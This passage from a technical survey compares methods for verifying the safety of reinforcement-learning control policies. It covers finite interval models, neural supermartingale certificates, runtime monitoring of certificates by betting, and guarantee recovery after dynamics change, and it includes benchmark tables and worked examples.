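These models are large because they cover the whole initial set at once. From a single starting state, each step has two possible outcomes, so 255 states are enough to compute the exact failure probability over seven steps. Like a simulation, this calculation applies to only one starting state, but it has no sampling error.

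In the 2022 study by Bacci and Parker, which covers random policies, the three tasks are:

- Bouncing ball: the agent can hit a ball downwards with a paddle, and it fails if the ball stops bouncing.
- Cruise control: the agent speeds up or slows down a car that follows another one, and it fails if it overtakes the car in front. The gap is 3 to 10 metres at the start.
- Pendulum: the agent fails if the pole leaves the range from which it can return to upright.

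The networks have two hidden layers, each with 32 units for the ball task and 64 for the other tasks. The next table gives selected results. An octagon is a region that also has diagonal edges. "Merged" means that the program reuses an earlier region when a new one lies inside it, which saves time but can loosen the bound.

| Task | Steps | Regions | Model size | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
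|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, narrow range of initial speeds | 20 | Rectangles, merged | 411 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, wide range of initial speeds | 20 | Rectangles, merged | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, wide range of initial speeds | 20 | Rectangles | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, wide range of initial speeds | 20 | Octagons, merged | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons, merged | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 |
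| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles, merged | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The octagons prove that the ball can't fail within 20 steps from any starting state, so the bounds of 0.63 and 0.006 for the same task are entirely approximation error. The shape of the regions mattered more here than their number, since the merged octagons gave a better bound than almost four times as many rectangles.

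The horizons are short, typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. If the pendulum keeps the 0.05-second step of the original Gym task, six steps cover 0.3 seconds. Most of the run time went into building the models, not solving them. The bounds concern only failure, so a policy that never brings the pole upright could pass. The bounds also assume that the software uses the correct softmax formula, not the misprinted one.

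### Policies in finite environments

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) verify policies in environments that already have finitely many states. Their program starts at the initial state, computes the network's action probabilities there, adds every state those actions can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2, this adds 0.3·0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving to B. The model checker Storm, a tool like PRISM, then calculates the probability of the event being checked.

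The program only has to evaluate the network, not bound its output over a region, so the network can be large. The largest policy has two layers of 1,024 units and plays a simplified version of Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. Its model has 40,960 states and took 22 minutes. A second task, with two moving obstacles on a grid, has 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and took about as long. On this task, the policy collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84.

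The Crazy Climber results also show why the randomness of a policy matters. The probability of ever colliding was 1 for the actual policy, but 0 when Gross and Spieker replaced it with its most probable action in each state. With no time limit, even a small chance of a bad move can add up to a certain collision. A certificate for the most probable actions would therefore prove nothing about the actual policy.

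Gross and Spieker argue that Bacci and Parker's methods scale poorly with network size. Their own method avoids this problem only because the environments are discrete. Applying it to a pendulum requires first replacing the continuous states with a grid, and unless that step bounds the error, the result is not a proof about the original system.

### What each method offers a user

Both approaches have been tested on an inverted pendulum. Badings and colleagues certified a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.999999 with no limit on the number of steps, in 137 seconds on average, while Bacci and Parker needed 71 minutes to show that the failure probability was at most 0.057 over six steps. But the tasks differed considerably. Badings and colleagues used a noisy pendulum with continuous actions and let the learner change the policy until the proof succeeded, whereas Bacci and Parker used a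 noiseless pendulum with three actions and a random policy that they did not change. The certificates also ran on a fast graphics card, and the finite models on a four-core desktop computer.

The table compares what the methods have achieved on neural policies with continuous states.

| | Neural certificates | Finite models |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | Three, or four with half of the runs failing; five in continuous time | Four |
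| Horizon | Unlimited | 6 to 20 steps |
| Strongest results | Reach-avoid probability of at least 0.999999 | Failure impossible on the ball task; at most 0.031 on cruise control |
| Policy | Usually adjusted during the proof | Unchanged |
| Effect of network size | Mostly through the Lipschitz constant | Each region needs bounds on the outputs |
| Other starting states | 1 − (1−p)·V(x), weaker where V is larger | A separate bound for each initial region |
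| Opposite bound | Needs a new certificate with reversed conditions | Solve again for the best case |

Interval models can also give bounds without a deadline, so the short horizons are a limit of the experiments. Interval models have more trouble with thresholds near 1. On the random walk, 100 cells still left an error of 0.013, 13,000 times the failure probability that a threshold of 0.999999 allows. A finite model does better when failure is impossible, because an interval can then be exactly zero, as it is for the ball.

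A RASM can also handle a random policy, since the average over the noise can include an average over the actions. The grid check then needs an extra margin, because the action probabilities change within a cell. If the probability of pushing left varies by 0.01 across a cell, and the average of V after a push to the left differs by 5 from the average after a push to the right, this variation alone can change the expected next value of V by 0.05. The margin would be large for steep certificates.

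The methods also differ in what the user learns when they fail to verify the policy. The certificate search ends with "Unknown", perhaps with a list of states where V violated a condition. A finite model always gives a number. If the lower and upper bounds on success lie on either side of the threshold, the user can refine the cells, and if both lie below it, the policy misses the threshold. The upper bound on success requires a lower bound on failure. Bacci and Parker count a region as failed if any of its states is unsafe, which is right for an upper bound on failure. For a lower bound, all of its states must be unsafe, and the solver must assume the best case at every choice. They don't compute this bound, but they mention a similar quantity that may help guide the refinement and warn that it is not necessarily a lower bound.

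Rechecking a certificate requires the two networks, the system's equations and one pass of the verifier. The training doesn't have to be repeated or trusted. Rechecking a finite model requires the cells, the intervals and the value of each cell. Checking the values takes one inequality per cell, or one per cell and step if there is a deadline. Confirming the intervals takes the most work, because they contain everything the proof assumes about the policy and the noise.

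### When the real system differs from the model

Both methods prove properties of a mathematical model. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) stresses that finite models require accurate knowledge of the system's dynamics. A user who can bound the model's error can include that bound in either method.

In a finite model, this means widening the intervals. Take the earlier example with the regions A and B, where x′ = x + π(x) + ω, and suppose that an unknown push of up to 0.05 in either direction is added at each step. On A, the centre of the next state's range now lies between −0.45 and 0.45 instead of −0.4 and 0.4, and on B between 0.35 and 1.25. The probability of moving from B straight to the unsafe set is therefore at most 0.125 instead of 0.1, and the lowest probability of moving from A to the target falls from 0.3 to 0.275. The worst case becomes

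a = 0.275 + 0.5·a + 0.225·b,
b = 0.375·a + 0.5·b,

so the bounds fall from 0.88 to 0.83 on A and from 0.71 to 0.62 on B. They hold for every push within the limit, even one that changes from step to step in the least convenient way.

The corresponding change to a certificate is a larger margin. As with rounded motor commands, the margin grows in proportion to the error. If the next state can be off by up to δ, the margin grows by L_V·δ, or by L_ℓ·δ for a logRASM. The pendulum certificates for p = 0.999999 had an average L_ℓ of 120. An error of 0.001 per step therefore adds 0.12 to the margin, so V has to fall by about another 11% at each step. A finer grid can't reduce this part of the margin, because the error is in the model and not in the check.

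Neither remedy helps against events that the model omits. If the real motor fails once in 10,000 runs and the model contains no such fault, the true reach-avoid probability can be as low as 0.9999, even if the certificate proves a higher bound. A threshold of 0.999999 is meaningful only if unmodelled failures occur in fewer than one in a million runs.

### Watching a certificate at run time

The size of the model error is often unknown before deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (October 2026) describes a program that observes the deployed system and raises an alarm when the certificate no longer seems to decrease as required. The program needs only the sequence of states, not a model of the system.

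A single rise in V proves nothing, since V only has to fall on average. The program therefore bets against the certificate with imaginary money. After each step from x to x′, it calculates a score, which for a RASM is

W = (V(x′) − V(x) + ε)/B.

B is a bound, fixed before the step, on how far the numerator can fall below zero. B = V(x) always works, because V(x′) can't be negative. The wealth starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by 1 + s·W, where the stake s is a number between 0 and 1 that the program also fixes before the step. As long as the expected decrease condition holds, the mean of W is at most zero, so the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. The program raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens if the condition holds is at most 5%, whatever the rule for choosing the stakes.

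The paper's example is a robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target and moves 0.01 closer or slips back by 0.01 at each step. The certificate is the distance. In the model, the robot slips with probability ¼, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. With B = 0.02, a slip scores ¾ and a forward step −¼, so the mean score is zero. If the real ground has a slope where the robot slips with probability ⅜ at the steepest point, the mean score there is 0.125. With a stake of ½, each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The wealth then grows by about 3.7% in a typical step and reaches 20 after roughly 80 steps at that steepness.

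This robot still reaches its target with probability 1, since even at the steepest point the distance falls by 0.0025 on average. The alarm is correct because the certificate's ε of 0.005 no longer holds, but a smaller ε would still prove that the robot arrives. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the policy again, but it doesn't show that the policy fails.

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that there is no violation than an alarm is that there is one. The paper proves that the program detects a violation with high probability if the violation lasts long enough. Suppose the mean score is at least m over a block of steps, no score exceeds 1, and one account holds all the money with a constant stake of m/2. A block of (8/m²)·log(400) steps then triggers the alarm with probability at least 95%. For m = 0.1 this is about 4,800 steps, and for m = 0.01 about 480,000.

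In practice m is unknown, so the program sets its stake from past scores, and the stake is zero while their weighted sum is zero or negative. This makes the program slow to respond to rare, large jumps. In the earlier gust example, V goes from 5 to 4 with probability 0.99 and to 200 with probability 0.01. Every score before the first gust is negative, so the stake is zero and the first gust earns nothing. Only a later gust can raise the alarm, and by then the system may have crashed.

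The experiments compare weighting all past scores equally, weighting recent ones more, and weighting those from nearby states more. The table gives the number of alarms in 50 runs, followed by the median delay in steps in brackets if at least half of the runs raised an alarm. The first three rows cover building heating and a pair of water tanks, and the last two cover a simple linear system with a standard feedback controller.

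| Change to the system | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating 8% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Heating 12% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Bursts of inflow, probability 0.45 per step | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Feedback 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Feedback 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building and the tanks, the certificate fails only in some regions and still decreases enough on average over the whole run. Weighting by nearby states helps because it keeps those regions separate. With 5% weaker feedback, the violation occurs at every step but is so small that every version detected it in fewer than half of the runs.

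The neural part of the experiments uses 16 pairs of policies and certificates from the work of Badings and colleagues, each with three strengths of disturbance. The program tested whether V still falls, or at least doesn't rise, on average. It raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs with weights for nearby states and in about 11% with either of the other weightings. These figures are hard to interpret. The original runs are short, so the researchers lengthened them by dividing the drift in each step by 20 and the noise by √20, and for most pairs they also weakened the controller. The certificates had never been verified for these slower systems and may fail on them even without a disturbance. For the building and the tanks, the researchers calculated which runs really contained a violation, but they didn't do so here, so the detection rate is unknown.

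The short original runs also suggest that a policy reaching its target in 20 steps rarely produces enough evidence in one run. The proof only requires each bet to be unfavourable while the certificate holds, so a user could carry the wealth over from one run to the next.

The same program could monitor a finite model, since the model's solution is itself a certificate v. The betting argument requires only that 1 − v is non-negative and never rises on average at undecided states.

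### Recovering a guarantee after a change

When the dynamics change in a known part of the state space, for instance because a patch of floor becomes slippery, *VeRecycle* (2025) can derive new guarantees from the smallest values of the original certificate, without training a new one.

A RASM V can still give a bound after the dynamics change in a region C. Let m be the smallest value of V on C. Until a run enters C, the changed system behaves exactly like the old one, so V still falls on average. If we count every entry into C as a failure, V is at least m on entry to C and at least λ on the unsafe set. Ville's inequality then gives a reach-avoid probability of at least 1 − 1/min(m, λ).

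Suppose the walk from 0 to 10 has changed in some unknown way at states 5 and above. The walker starts at 2 and reaches 0 before 5 with probability 0.935. The three certificates x/2, 2^(x−2) and (2.3^x − 1)/4.29 have the values 2.5, 8 and 14.8 at state 5, so the recovered bounds are 0.6, 0.875 and 0.932. A certificate that was nearly exact before the change gives a nearly exact bound after it. With a finite model, one can likewise give every transition out of the changed cells the interval from 0 to 1 and solve the model again, which gives exactly 0.935 for the walk.

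The method gives no useful bound if the change affects states that the system has to pass through. For example, V is below 1 at the walker's state 1, so the formula gives a negative bound if the dynamics there change. The user then has to certify the new dynamics, at least for that region.

*VeRecycle* reports that its recovered guarantees are competitive with full re-certification in some scenarios, particularly when the controller consists of several policies, and that they take about a thousandth of the computation. The method suits these controllers because a slippery patch in one room, for example, affects only the steps through that room. The bounds for the other steps remain valid, and the planner can choose a different route if the bound for the affected step drops too far.

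The method requires the user to know where the dynamics changed. An alarm from the monitoring program doesn't provide this, because it rejects the decrease condition somewhere along the observed run and gives no information about states the run never visited.
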